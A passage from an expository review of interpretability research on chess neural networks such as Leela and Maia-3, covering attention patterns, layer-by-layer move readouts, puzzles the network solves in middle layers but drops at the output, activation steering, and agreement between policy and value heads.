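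*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture for Leela and for Maia-3, a family of networks that predict human players' moves. Its attention is the sum of two parts, one that compares the contents of two squares and one, called geometric attention bias, that depends on the whole board, as smolgen does.

Across 30,000 positions in Maia-3, the geometric part of a given square's attention pattern stayed much the same from one position to the next (an average correlation of 0.77), but it differed almost completely between squares within one position (0.005). The part that compares contents varied much more between positions (0.23) but was similar across squares within one position (0.82). The geometric part seems to supply the ways pieces can move, while the other part seems to pick out which pieces matter in the position.

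The geometric part can still change during a game. In the Leela version, head L14H11 covers many kinds of piece movement early on and mostly king movement in the endgame. A head's role in tactical puzzles may therefore not hold in other positions.

Monroe and colleagues also trained a transcoder on layers 3 and 4 of Maia-3's eight layers. Some of its features mark squares where a knight could give check, and others mark an enemy king at risk of back-rank mate. They labelled the first 20 features in each layer and couldn't interpret at least six of them. They call the interpretability results preliminary and report no test of whether the features affect the choice of move.

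Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as an input, so the same network can imitate weak or strong players without any change to its weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised this input from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100 and removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn at every setting. The study summarises the results as an average depth:

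$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total change in a move's score from removing the heads of layer $\ell$ one at a time.

Between the lowest and highest ratings, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks of the king and queen and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at every rating step for all four pieces. Ordinary quiet moves also shifted deeper. Blunders did too, even though they became less probable as the rating rose, so growing confidence in the move doesn't explain the shift.

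One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. The contributions of heads L5H2 and L7H12 grew four- to eightfold, and these heads accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at a rating of 2500. L5H2 attends along knight moves, often linking a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could fork it. Litman suggests that stronger play uses specialised heads in the deeper layers in addition to a simpler early one.

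More specialised heads do not necessarily mean more look-ahead. Litman measured how much further a puzzle's solution shifted than the best other move in the same position. The extra shift was 0.154 layers for mates in one, 0.098 for mates in two and 0.115 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices, the theme behind most of the evidence in Leela, the extra shift was indistinguishable from zero. If the deeper layers extended the line of play as the rating rose, the extra shift should have been larger for longer mates.

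The result applies less directly to Leela, because Maia-3 learned from human moves and Leela learned from the results of a search. Litman's main experiments used only the 23-million-weight version of Maia-3, though early results from a smaller and a larger version suggest the same conclusion.

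## Winning moves that Leela finds in middle layers and drops at the end

The experiments that traced future moves inside Leela mostly used puzzles it solves. Leela might run the same look-ahead in puzzles it fails, with something else determining its move. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out, after each layer, the move Leela would choose. They found puzzles where a middle layer picks the winning move but the output doesn't. The latest revision, titled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adds experiments on the cause.

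### Reading a move out of every layer

In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total and rescales only the copy it works from. The logit lens can therefore pass the total from any layer almost directly to the output head. Leela's layers rescale the total itself, twice per layer:

$$h'_\ell=\mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha h_{\ell-1}+A_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big),\qquad h_\ell=\mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha h'_\ell+F_\ell(h'_\ell)\big)$$

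Here $A_\ell$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, $F_\ell$ is the output of the small network that processes each square, and $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34. LN (layer normalisation) subtracts the average of a square's activations, divides by their spread, and applies learned scales and offsets. The policy head was trained on activations that have passed through all of these steps.

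Sandmann and colleagues set $A$ and $F$ to zero in the later layers, recalculated the averages and spreads for the shortened network, and removed the later layers' offsets. Keeping the offsets changed the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points. Some versions of the lens train a small translator for each layer to reproduce the final output, but that training would penalise the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues are studying.

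The team then treated each layer as a separate player. Every pair of layers played 400 games from 200 standard openings, with each layer always choosing its top move. The results are given as Elo ratings, the usual chess scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

| Move read from | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 4 | 908 |
| Layer 6 | 997 |
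| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Output, after layer 14 | 2268 |

Between layers 6 and 11, the rating rises by only 120 points. The last three layers add 1,151 points, which is 60% of the total gain. The jump begins at layer 12, which contains the look-ahead head L12H12.

The late layers reorder the moves as well as increasing confidence in an earlier choice. On 10,000 positions from games played by computers, the early layers' ranking of the moves correlated negatively with the final ranking, and the correlation stayed low until around layer 12. In language models of the GPT-2 family, by contrast, the ranking moved toward its final order at a nearly even rate across the layers.

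In one puzzle that Leela solves, the top move changes between layers. Black wins with a knight check on g3, a pawn takes the knight, and a rook moves to h6 and gives mate. The knight move is on top at layer 6 with 26.7%, but at layers 9 and 10 it falls behind a queen check that loses the queen. At layer 12 the top move is the rook move to h6, with 51.7%, and the knight move reaches 87.5% only at the output. The rook move is the third move of the winning line, so it is too early to play it at layer 12's position in the puzzle. The middle layers may store it on h6 as part of the plan, and the policy head, which scores moves from the squares they involve, may then treat it as a candidate for the current turn. If so, the top move at a middle layer is sometimes a by-product of the lens.

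### What counts as a forgotten puzzle

A forgotten puzzle is one in which the winning first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues found such puzzles in this network and in four other Leela networks of different sizes and generations.

For closer study, the researchers collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles from about 900,000 on Lichess, using filters modelled on those of Jenner and colleagues. The line had to be at least three moves long. Little Demon 2, the much smaller comparison network, had to give the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply more than 70%. Leela had to give more than 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so it can finish the line even though it doesn't start it. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, for comparison.

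In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, Leela plays a quiet move instead.

### A queen capture that falls from 88% to 6%

In the paper's main example, Black can force mate, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check. The table shows the probabilities of that move and four others at different depths in the network.

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
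|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1, check (wins) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2, check | 23.8% | 31.0% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Rook to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 13.3% |

The three moves that take over are retreats or defensive moves, and Stockfish puts Black more than four pawns behind after each of them.

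The winning move already ranks first at layer 0, but this isn't evidence of look-ahead, because Black's four possible queen captures share 98% of the probability there. The network seems to give queen captures high probability in general, and one of them happens to win. By layer 12 the other three have only 6% between them, so something in the network has separated the winning capture from the rest. The definition of a forgotten puzzle counts a winning capture as "found" even if only the first layers rank it highly, though the network may never have computed why it wins.

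Zeroing the L12H12 attention entry that links the third move's square to the first move's square lowers the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, a drop of 1.79 in log-odds. So the output depends on the look-ahead even here, but other influences outweigh it.

Sometimes the replacement moves are reasonable. In another puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a rook with a capture on g4, but the move's probability falls from 88.0% at layer 10 to 12.1% at the output. The two cautious rook moves that overtake it lead to positions that Stockfish rates as almost equal.

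### Whether look-ahead still runs

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles to check this beyond single examples. The winning move's probability is already low in these puzzles, so they loosened the rule for altered boards. An alteration now had to lower the move's log-odds by at least 1, instead of pushing its probability below 10%.

Activation patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles. The squares of the third and later moves mattered far more than other squares, and their information moved to the first move's square in the later layers. The team counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square lowered the winning move's log-odds more than 95% of patches on a random square did. This held in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles where the team could run the test cleanly.

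The L12H12 ablation result also held on forgotten puzzles. Ablating the single entry lowered the winning move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of them, and in 61.6% it lowered the log-odds more than ablating the head's other 4,095 entries together. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* had identified four further heads. Ablating L12H17 and L13H3 had similar effects, while ablating L11H10 and L11H13 had no visible effect.

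These results show that the information is present and affects the output, but not that it caused the winning move to rank first. To test this, the team took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead is present and the winning move still ranks first at layer 13, the second-to-last layer. They then cut attention entries and checked again which move ranked first at layer 13.

| What the team cut | Winning move loses first place | Its log-odds fall by more than 1 |
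|---|---|---|
| The L12H12 entry from the third move's square to the first's | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| The strongest other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| The L12H12 entry and its counterpart in L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |

The winning move often has only a narrow lead at layer 13, where its median probability is 39%, so even the controls sometimes displace it. The gap between 29.9% and 9.8% is still good evidence that look-ahead helped find the move in a substantial share of these puzzles. The true share is probably higher, because the information can reach the first move's square by other routes.

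However, the test leaves out many forgotten puzzles. The winning move ranks first at layer 13 in 3,781 of the 8,648 (44%). In the rest, it lost first place at an earlier layer, and some of those cases may resemble the queen captures at layer 0.

Probes correctly predicted the third move's destination square in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from harder positions rather than weaker look-ahead. The team had to supply the correct first move to train these probes, because Leela's own choice in a forgotten puzzle is wrong by definition.

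Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the model "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". The evidence for many of the puzzles fits the claim that the model computes the solution, but the claim that it does not use it is too strong. Cutting the look-ahead entry also lowers the winning move's probability at the output, so the network does use the solution but gives it too little weight.

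### Measuring what each layer favours

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers carry a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used the terms of Stockfish 8's handwritten formula, which the AlphaZero probing study also used as concepts. For each concept, they calculated how much the moves a layer favours would change its value, rather than probing the activations for it.

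If $c(s)$ is a concept's value in position $s$, and move $m$ leads to position $s'$, the move changes the concept by $\Delta c_m = c(s')-c(s)$, seen from the moving player's side. The concept preference of layer $\ell$ is the average change, weighted by the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$ that the layer gives each move:

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_{m}\pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a position offers only two moves. A quiet move improves the player's king safety by 10 hundredths of a pawn, and an attacking move worsens it by 30. A layer that gives these moves probabilities of 70% and 30% has a king-safety preference of 7 − 9 = −2, and a layer that gives them 90% and 10% has a preference of 9 − 3 = +6.

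The team averaged this over 10,000 positions from computer games and classed four concepts as safety-related: the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, the player's threats and the opponent's threats. Early and middle layers favoured moves that expose the opponent's king and create threats. From about layer 11, the preference shifted steadily towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

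The trend is clear, but it doesn't by itself show an error. The same layers add over a thousand rating points, and most reckless attacks in ordinary games fail. A network that was learning to tell sound attacks from unsound ones would show the same shift. The sizes of the network's preferences for different concepts are also hard to compare, since many terms are zero in positions without the relevant pieces.

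### Steering against safe play

To test whether this preference causes the failures, the team steered the network against it. For each concept and layer, it calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the output's preference for the concept, averaged over 10,000 positions from ordinary games and all 64 squares. It then added this direction to every square:

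$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell+\alpha\,\overline{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}\;\hat v,\qquad \hat v=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\nabla_{h_\ell}\Delta c_L]}{\lVert\mathbb{E}[\nabla_{h_\ell}\Delta c_L]\rVert}$$

Here $\Delta c_L$ is the concept preference at the output, $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $\overline{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}$ is the average length of a square's activations. The strength $\alpha$ ranged from −1.5 to 1.5, and negative values steer away from the concept. The team tried every concept and layer on 10,000 general puzzles. For each of 200 random splits, they chose the strength on one half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other.

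Without steering, Leela solved 88.6% of these puzzles. The best result was 92.4%, from steering at layer 13 to reduce the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats. A joint search over concept, layer and strength, with all of Stockfish's terms as candidate concepts, selected a safety-related concept in all 200 splits, and the opponent's threats at layer 13 in 180 of them.

As a control, the team steered along 50 random directions, choosing their strengths by the same procedure. Three of the four safety-related concepts clearly beat the average of these random directions at every layer. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, helped only in the last layers and reached 90.9%.

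With the strength fixed at its best value, $\alpha=-0.5$, the network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before, but failed 129 that it had solved, about 1.5% of its earlier successes. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in this set and 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten, around 40% of the network's original failures.

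On the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, after removing 53 that appeared in both sets, the same setting recovered 71.7%. This is a fair test of whether the effect transfers, since the collection wasn't used to choose the setting. But Leela already fails every puzzle in the collection, so the 129 broken puzzles are a better guide to how much the change harms its play. Changing all 64 squares by half the average length of a square's activations is also a large intervention.

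The 34.4% is hard to explain if steering only removes a late override, because no layer had the solution in those puzzles. Steering may make the network more likely to play forcing moves in general, which helps in puzzles because the solution is nearly always a forcing move.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this objection by measuring how well each of 31 concepts separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that separate them better also steered somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the vulnerability of the opponent's king all steered better than this relation predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation among the other 27 concepts. So a preference for forcing moves explains part of the effect, and the safety-related concepts contribute something beyond it.

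Steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king worked almost as well, solving 92.1% of puzzles, though it made Leela fail 186 it had previously solved. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered, the winning move's probability stayed close to its unsteered value through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared in the final layer. Early steering therefore seems to weaken the final layer's effect without improving the calculation before it.

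### What the search would have asked for

Leela's policy head is trained to match a search, not to solve puzzles. If the search also preferred the quiet move in these positions, dropping the winning move would be correct by the training objective. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the self-play search on every puzzle, with the settings that generated the network's training data. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits on forgotten puzzles. Its settings made it try almost every legal move at least once, so a tiny probability from the policy head couldn't keep it from trying the winning move.

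| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Search visits on the winning move (average) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Layer 13's probability for it (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| The output's probability for it (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Policy loss of layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Policy loss of the output | 2.22 | 0.52 |

On forgotten puzzles, search gave the winning move the most visits in 99.4% of cases. The training objective would therefore have rewarded that move, so the error comes from the network. If such positions never came up in training, the network had to generalise to them from others.

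Measured by policy loss, layer 13 was closer to the search than the output was in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. Some of that contrast comes from how the team sorted the puzzles, since any other layer will tend to look better on puzzles chosen because the output failed them. Still, the last layer raises the loss by about 0.5 on a forgotten puzzle and lowers it by about 0.5 on a solved one, and solved puzzles outnumber forgotten ones by 2.7 to 1. Training lowers the average loss, so it would keep a last layer that behaves like this.

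### How much search repairs the mistake

The full engine chooses moves using search and a value head as well as the policy head. The team ran it with its default settings and different limits on the number of positions it could examine. They also ran a version in which the policy head reads layer 13 while the value head still uses the whole network. The table shows how often each played the winning first move.

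| Positions examined | Forgotten, normal output | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

When the engine searches only one position, it plays the policy head's top move, so by definition the normal version scores 0% on forgotten puzzles and 100% on solved ones. Searching 128 positions is enough to find most of the forgotten moves, because the value head usually rates the position after the winning move correctly and a few visits then draw the search towards that move.

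These results also suggest that layer 13's preferences, as read by the lens, are not just noise from a policy head reading activations in the wrong format. Noise would guide a search poorly, but on forgotten puzzles these preferences guide it better than the normal output at every budget. On solved puzzles, the last layer has a large advantage when the budget is one position, but almost none by 32.

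### How far "safety priors" explains the failures

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgotten puzzles to "safety priors", learned preferences for safe play that are usually right. (These are different from the move probabilities that the search uses as priors.) The strongest evidence is that steering changes the move as predicted, works better than steering in random directions, and also works on puzzles that weren't used to choose the steering direction.

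The paper acknowledges three limits. It doesn't describe how the network implements the preference. It tests interventions on only one network, although forgotten puzzles occur in several, and it uses Stockfish's evaluation terms, applied only one move ahead, as a proxy for what the network represents.

The last limit matters most for the interpretation. Right after a sacrifice, Stockfish's formula counts the lost piece but not the mate that follows, so almost any sacrifice looks unsafe by this measure. Sandmann and colleagues define safe play to include avoiding sacrifices and preferring quiet moves. Under that definition, "safety priors override the solution" comes close to restating that the network plays quiet moves where it should sacrifice. Steering adds the finding that a single direction, calculated from ordinary games, can shift this tendency across thousands of puzzles.

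The findings fit a network that adds up many learned considerations, including look-ahead and caution. They fit less well with a network that works out a line and then plays it. But the last layers could still be comparing winning chances. A network that estimated each move's chances and systematically underrated sacrifices would also drop the winning move late, and steering it to give threats less weight could work by raising its estimates for sacrifices.

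## Whether Leela's value estimate agrees with its move choice

If Leela plays the first move of a mating attack because it has found the mate, its value head should also rate the position as winning. It may not if Leela plays the move only because similar moves worked in similar positions. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a September 2024 post by the user p.b. on the discussion forum LessWrong, bases a test on this idea.

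### A test with composed chess problems

The test began with 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, a German association for chess composition. Composers design these positions to be hard to solve, and the positions look unlike the games Leela learned from. A network that relies on familiar patterns should therefore do worse on them. p.b. removed the problems with invented rules and used Stockfish to check the solutions, which left 54,424 problems where White moves first and wins. In many of them, White has an overwhelming advantage and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela was not trained to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 are forced mates that take White fewer than ten turns.

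Leela's policy head chose the winning move in slightly more than half of the problems. p.b. then checked whether the results looked like the product of calculation:

- A longer mate is usually harder to calculate, but Leela solved long mates more often than short ones. p.b. suggests that the first move of a short problem tends to be more surprising, because the composer has fewer later moves to work with.
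- The value head gave White a winning chance of about 40% on the mates that Leela solved and about 30% on those it failed. Neither figure depended on the length of the mate.
- On correctly solved problems, the average winning chance fell to zero when White was too far behind in material, although White was winning in every position.

p.b. concludes that Leela notices tactical themes that might add up to an attack, without determining whether the attack works. The post allows that look-ahead may occasionally contribute, but rules out that deliberate calculation accounts for a substantial part of Leela's success at puzzles.

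The material result is the most informative of the three, because a player who has found a forced mate has no reason to care about being a rook down. The result on length is weaker, since it depends on the habits of composers. Also, p.b. compared the full range of estimates for solved and unsolved problems and found little difference, which makes it less likely that the 40% average includes a group of mates that the value head rates as certain wins.

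### Recognising a pattern or calculating a line

p.b. had first raised the objection in the comments on the post in which Jenner and colleagues presented their results. It concerns the knight puzzle, where White gives up a knight on g6 and then mates with a rook on h4. A network could learn that the knight move is often good when the black king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. At first it would sometimes play the move when the attack fails. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

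p.b. calls this multi-move pattern recognition. Because such a network would also need information about h4, p.b. argues that the patching results can't show how Leela arrived at it. A network that looks ahead would apply a general procedure, predicting the next moves and assessing the position they lead to. It could then handle a combination of pieces that never came up in training.

Jenner replied that the two descriptions are ends of a continuous range. A network might learn a rule for these exact squares, or one that also covers the mirror image. It might learn more generally that the pawn on h7 can't safely capture on g6 because doing so opens the file to the king, which would apply to other sacrifices on g6. Each of these rules is closer to a general procedure than the one before. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and considered the attention-head results the best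 evidence that it uses the same mechanisms in many different positions.

p.b. answered with a thought experiment. Suppose a network learns both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. The trainers remove one tactical theme from the mate-prediction examples but leave it in the move examples. A network that looks ahead could still predict these mates, by following the moves it knows to be good and assessing the final position. A network that matches patterns would fail, because it never saw the theme paired with a forced mate. p.b. expected a success rate near zero. Jenner expected the network to succeed if the theme was narrow, but was much less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. He added that success would be more likely if the two predictions shared most of their computation.

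This experiment would be more informative than further patching in Leela, since it tests generalisation directly and doesn't require agreement on where pattern recognition ends. But it wouldn't separate the accounts cleanly because, as Jenner's answer implies, a network whose two outputs share a trunk could carry the missing theme from one task to the other without following the line.

### Jenner's reply on the choice of puzzles

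Jenner's main reply to the composed-problem test was that the problems are too hard. He suspected that Leela doesn't understand many of them and finds the first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural for other reasons. It would then be unsurprising for Leela to estimate only a modest chance of winning, and this would show little about the puzzles it does understand. His team had used the smaller comparison network to filter out puzzles that can be solved this way. p.b. had considered a similar filter but expected critics to say that the puzzles were deliberately chosen to be hard for such networks.

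By the end of the exchange, Jenner and p.b. disagreed about less than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns. He objected to the phrase "ruled out" because p.b.'s problems are also a narrow sample. p.b. believed that a network moving towards search must reach a turning point where it starts to replace stored knowledge with a general algorithm, and that Leela hasn't reached it. Jenner saw no such point between a table of memorised answers and a brute-force search.

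They also discussed retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one king. p.b. argued that look-ahead should carry over to this task, while most ordinary patterns would be useless. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mainly for reasons closer to pattern recognition, so the two would have interpreted the same result differently.

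Another weakness of the composed-problem test is that a value estimate covers everything a player might do from a position, including mistakes. If a network plays the winning move half the time and all other moves lose, the correct estimate for its own play is 50%, even if it would estimate 100% after the winning move. A network may therefore have found the mate when it estimates only a 40% chance of winning. A better test would be to play the winning move and read the value head again.

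### The value head before and after the winning move

Sandmann and colleagues did this on their 8,648 forgotten puzzles and on the 23,601 that Leela solves. The table shows the average estimates for the player to move.

| Value head's estimate | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Win, in the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Draw, in the puzzle position | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Loss, in the puzzle position | 36.3% | 15.4% |
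| Win, after the winning move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

In the puzzle position, Leela's value estimate is 41 points higher for solved puzzles than for forgotten ones, compared with a gap of about 10 points between solved and unsolved mates among the composed problems. This supports Jenner's point that the choice of puzzles matters, since the gap is much larger on puzzles selected so that a correct move probably reflects look-ahead. But the gap also partly reflects the filter for solved puzzles, which required Leela to give the winning move at least 50% and so selected positions it handles confidently.

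In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the winning move above the position after the move Leela chose. These value estimates and the move choice come from different inputs, so they don't contradict each other. In the puzzle position itself, the value head gives a loss a higher probability than a win, and the policy head ranks another move above the winning one, so both miss the win. The value head detects it only when the network runs again with the winning move already on the board. By then, the line is one move shorter and the sacrifice, if there is one, has already happened.

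In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, the search that generates training targets also failed to favour the winning move. In most of these, the value head rated the position after that move as losing, so the search gave it few visits.

### Comparing the estimate with the policy's own moves

A value estimate should match the results of the moves that the player will make. The Bellman equation, a basic identity in the theory of learning by reward, expresses this as

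$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_m \pi(m\mid s)\;V^{\pi}(s\to m)$$

Here $s$ is the position, $\pi(m\mid s)$ is the probability that the player chooses move $m$, and $V^{\pi}(s\to m)$ is the value of the position after that move, from the same player's point of view. The value of a position is therefore the average value of the positions it can lead to, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each one. Sandmann and colleagues calculated the right-hand side with Leela's policy head as the player and its value head rating each resulting position. They compared this one-move expansion with the value head's direct estimate:

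| | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, direct estimate | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% |
| Forgotten, one-move expansion | 23.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% |
| Solved, direct estimate | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% |
| Solved, one-move expansion | 70.4% | 13.6% | 16.0% |

The two estimates are close on the chance of winning forgotten puzzles and the chance of losing solved ones. The largest mismatch is in the chance of a draw, which is higher in the direct estimate by 6.2 points on forgotten puzzles and 8.0 on solved ones.

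The expansion also explains why the value head gives a forgotten puzzle any winning chance. On average, the policy head still gives the winning move 16.9% of the probability, and the value head gives a 75.7% chance of winning after it. That move contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 points. Most of the rest comes from moves that Stockfish rates as roughly equal or slightly better for the player. Moves that leave the player more than two pawns behind receive 27.0% of the probability but contribute only 0.9 points.

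The agreement is surprising because moves in the training games followed the search's visits, not the policy head alone, and on forgotten puzzles 93.1% of those visits go to the winning move. Since that move wins about 75.6% of the time, the expansion would come to around 70% if weighted by visits. The value head's estimate is 21.6%, close to what the policy head would achieve by itself. The two heads probably agree because both use the same trunk's output and so share the same error about the position.

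### How often the two heads disagree elsewhere

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) points out that AlphaZero's loss rewards accurate policy and value outputs separately, with no term for their consistency, and reports that the two often contradict each other in practice. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) measures this mismatch in AlphaZero programs trained on tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. It converts the value estimates after each possible move into move probabilities, then calculates the KL divergence between AlphaZero's usual move probabilities and the value-based ones.

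To fix this, both works propose choosing at random, for each move, whether to select it using the usual probabilities or the value comparison. Since either output may determine the move, training pushes the two to agree.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela on 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Leela evaluated each position, played its recommended move, and evaluated the resulting position. With search limited to a single position, the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to +1 in 11.2% of cases, and by more than 1.0 in 0.5%. With a search of 400 positions, it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.2% of cases.

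Fluri and colleagues treat large shifts as errors, because playing the best move shouldn't change the value of a position under perfect play. This standard is too strict for the network alone. By the Bellman equation, the estimate before a move averages over every move the policy might play, so choosing one can change the estimate even if the policy and value heads are perfectly consistent. Still, a shift of more than 1.0 means roughly that a likely win has become a likely loss, or the reverse, and this is rare in ordinary play even without search.

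### A queen sacrifice worked through

One of the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues describe shows how much the heads can differ in a single position. Black can force mate by capturing on b1 with the queen, which gives check. The white king takes the queen, and a rook mates on a1. The queen capture ranks first from layer 8 to layer 13, where its probability is 57.0%. At the output it drops to 35.99%, just behind a pawn move to b5 at 36.12%. Stockfish puts Black about four pawns behind after the pawn move.

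Using the value head's estimate after each of the 36 legal moves, the one-move expansion is:

| Black's move | Policy head's probability | Chance of winning after it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes b1 | 35.99% | 99.3% | 35.74 points |
| Pawn to b5 | 36.12% | 0.2% | 0.07 points |
| The other 34 moves together | 27.89% | 0.2% or less each | 0.01 points |
| Total | 100% | | 35.8% |

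The value head's direct estimate for the same position is 8.3%. If the capture wins and every other move loses, that would be the right forecast for a player who plays the capture about one time in twelve, but the policy head gives it a probability of more than one in three.

Two other forgotten puzzles show the same kind of gap. In one, White captures on c8 with the queen and mates on the back rank. The other is the rook sacrifice on g4 described earlier.

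| Winning move | Policy head's probability | Chance of winning after it | Chance of winning after Leela's choice | One-move expansion | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes b1 | 36.0% | 99.3% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 8.3% |
| Queen takes c8 | 28.7% | 100.0% | 0.3% | 28.9% | 12.3% |
| Rook takes g4 | 12.1% | 97.9% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 4.5% |

In all three puzzles, the direct estimate is less than half of the expansion. Since the averages over all forgotten puzzles nearly match, the direct estimate must exceed the expansion in many others. The Bellman equation therefore holds for Leela on average but can fail badly in a given position.

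In the rook puzzle, the second reading underrates Leela's choice, a check on f1. The value head gives Black a 73.6% chance of losing after the check, although the position is almost equal. It still ranks the two moves correctly, by a wide margin.

Comparing the value head's estimates after each possible move would pick the winning move in each of these puzzles. The policy head gives the queen capture on b1 and the pawn move almost the same probability, although the value head's estimates after them differ by 99 points. If the trunk held an estimate for each move as good as the one the value head produces a move later, and the policy head chose the move with the highest estimate, Leela would play the capture. The puzzles are therefore evidence against that version of the first account, in which the network estimates each move's winning chances and plays the best move. They are also ordinary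 puzzles, since 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate and about half of these are mates in two, like this one.

Inaccurate first-pass estimates could still lead the network to rate the pawn move slightly above the capture, even without a separate preference for safe play. If the policy head plays the capture 36% of the time and the other moves almost never win, a direct estimate of an 8.3% chance of winning implies that the network's first pass gives the capture only about a 23% chance. The pawn move wins 0.2% of the time, so the network should still prefer the capture unless it also overrates the pawn move. It may well do so, because the direct estimate includes a 10.6% chance of a draw, while the expansion gives only 0.4%.

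The set includes only puzzles that the policy head fails, so the 97.0% is the value head's success rate on those puzzles and doesn't show how often the policy head fails. In the 10,000 general puzzles, the policy head usually finds the move that a value comparison would favour, but in several hundred it misses a difference in value that one more pass through the network makes clear.

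## Chess play driven directly by a value estimate

Leela's policy head sometimes picks one move when its value head would rate the position after another far higher. A program avoids this mismatch if it estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. Such programs show how well a neural network plays, and what mistakes it makes, when it chooses moves by estimated winning chances.

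### A transformer trained on Stockfish's win estimates

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built such a program at Google DeepMind. They took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and gave Stockfish 16 50 milliseconds for every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion ratings. Stockfish rates positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and the team converted each rating $c$ into a winning chance:

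$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

A one-pawn lead converts to a win percentage of 59%, and a ten-pawn lead to 97.5%. A forced mate counts as 100%, however long it takes.

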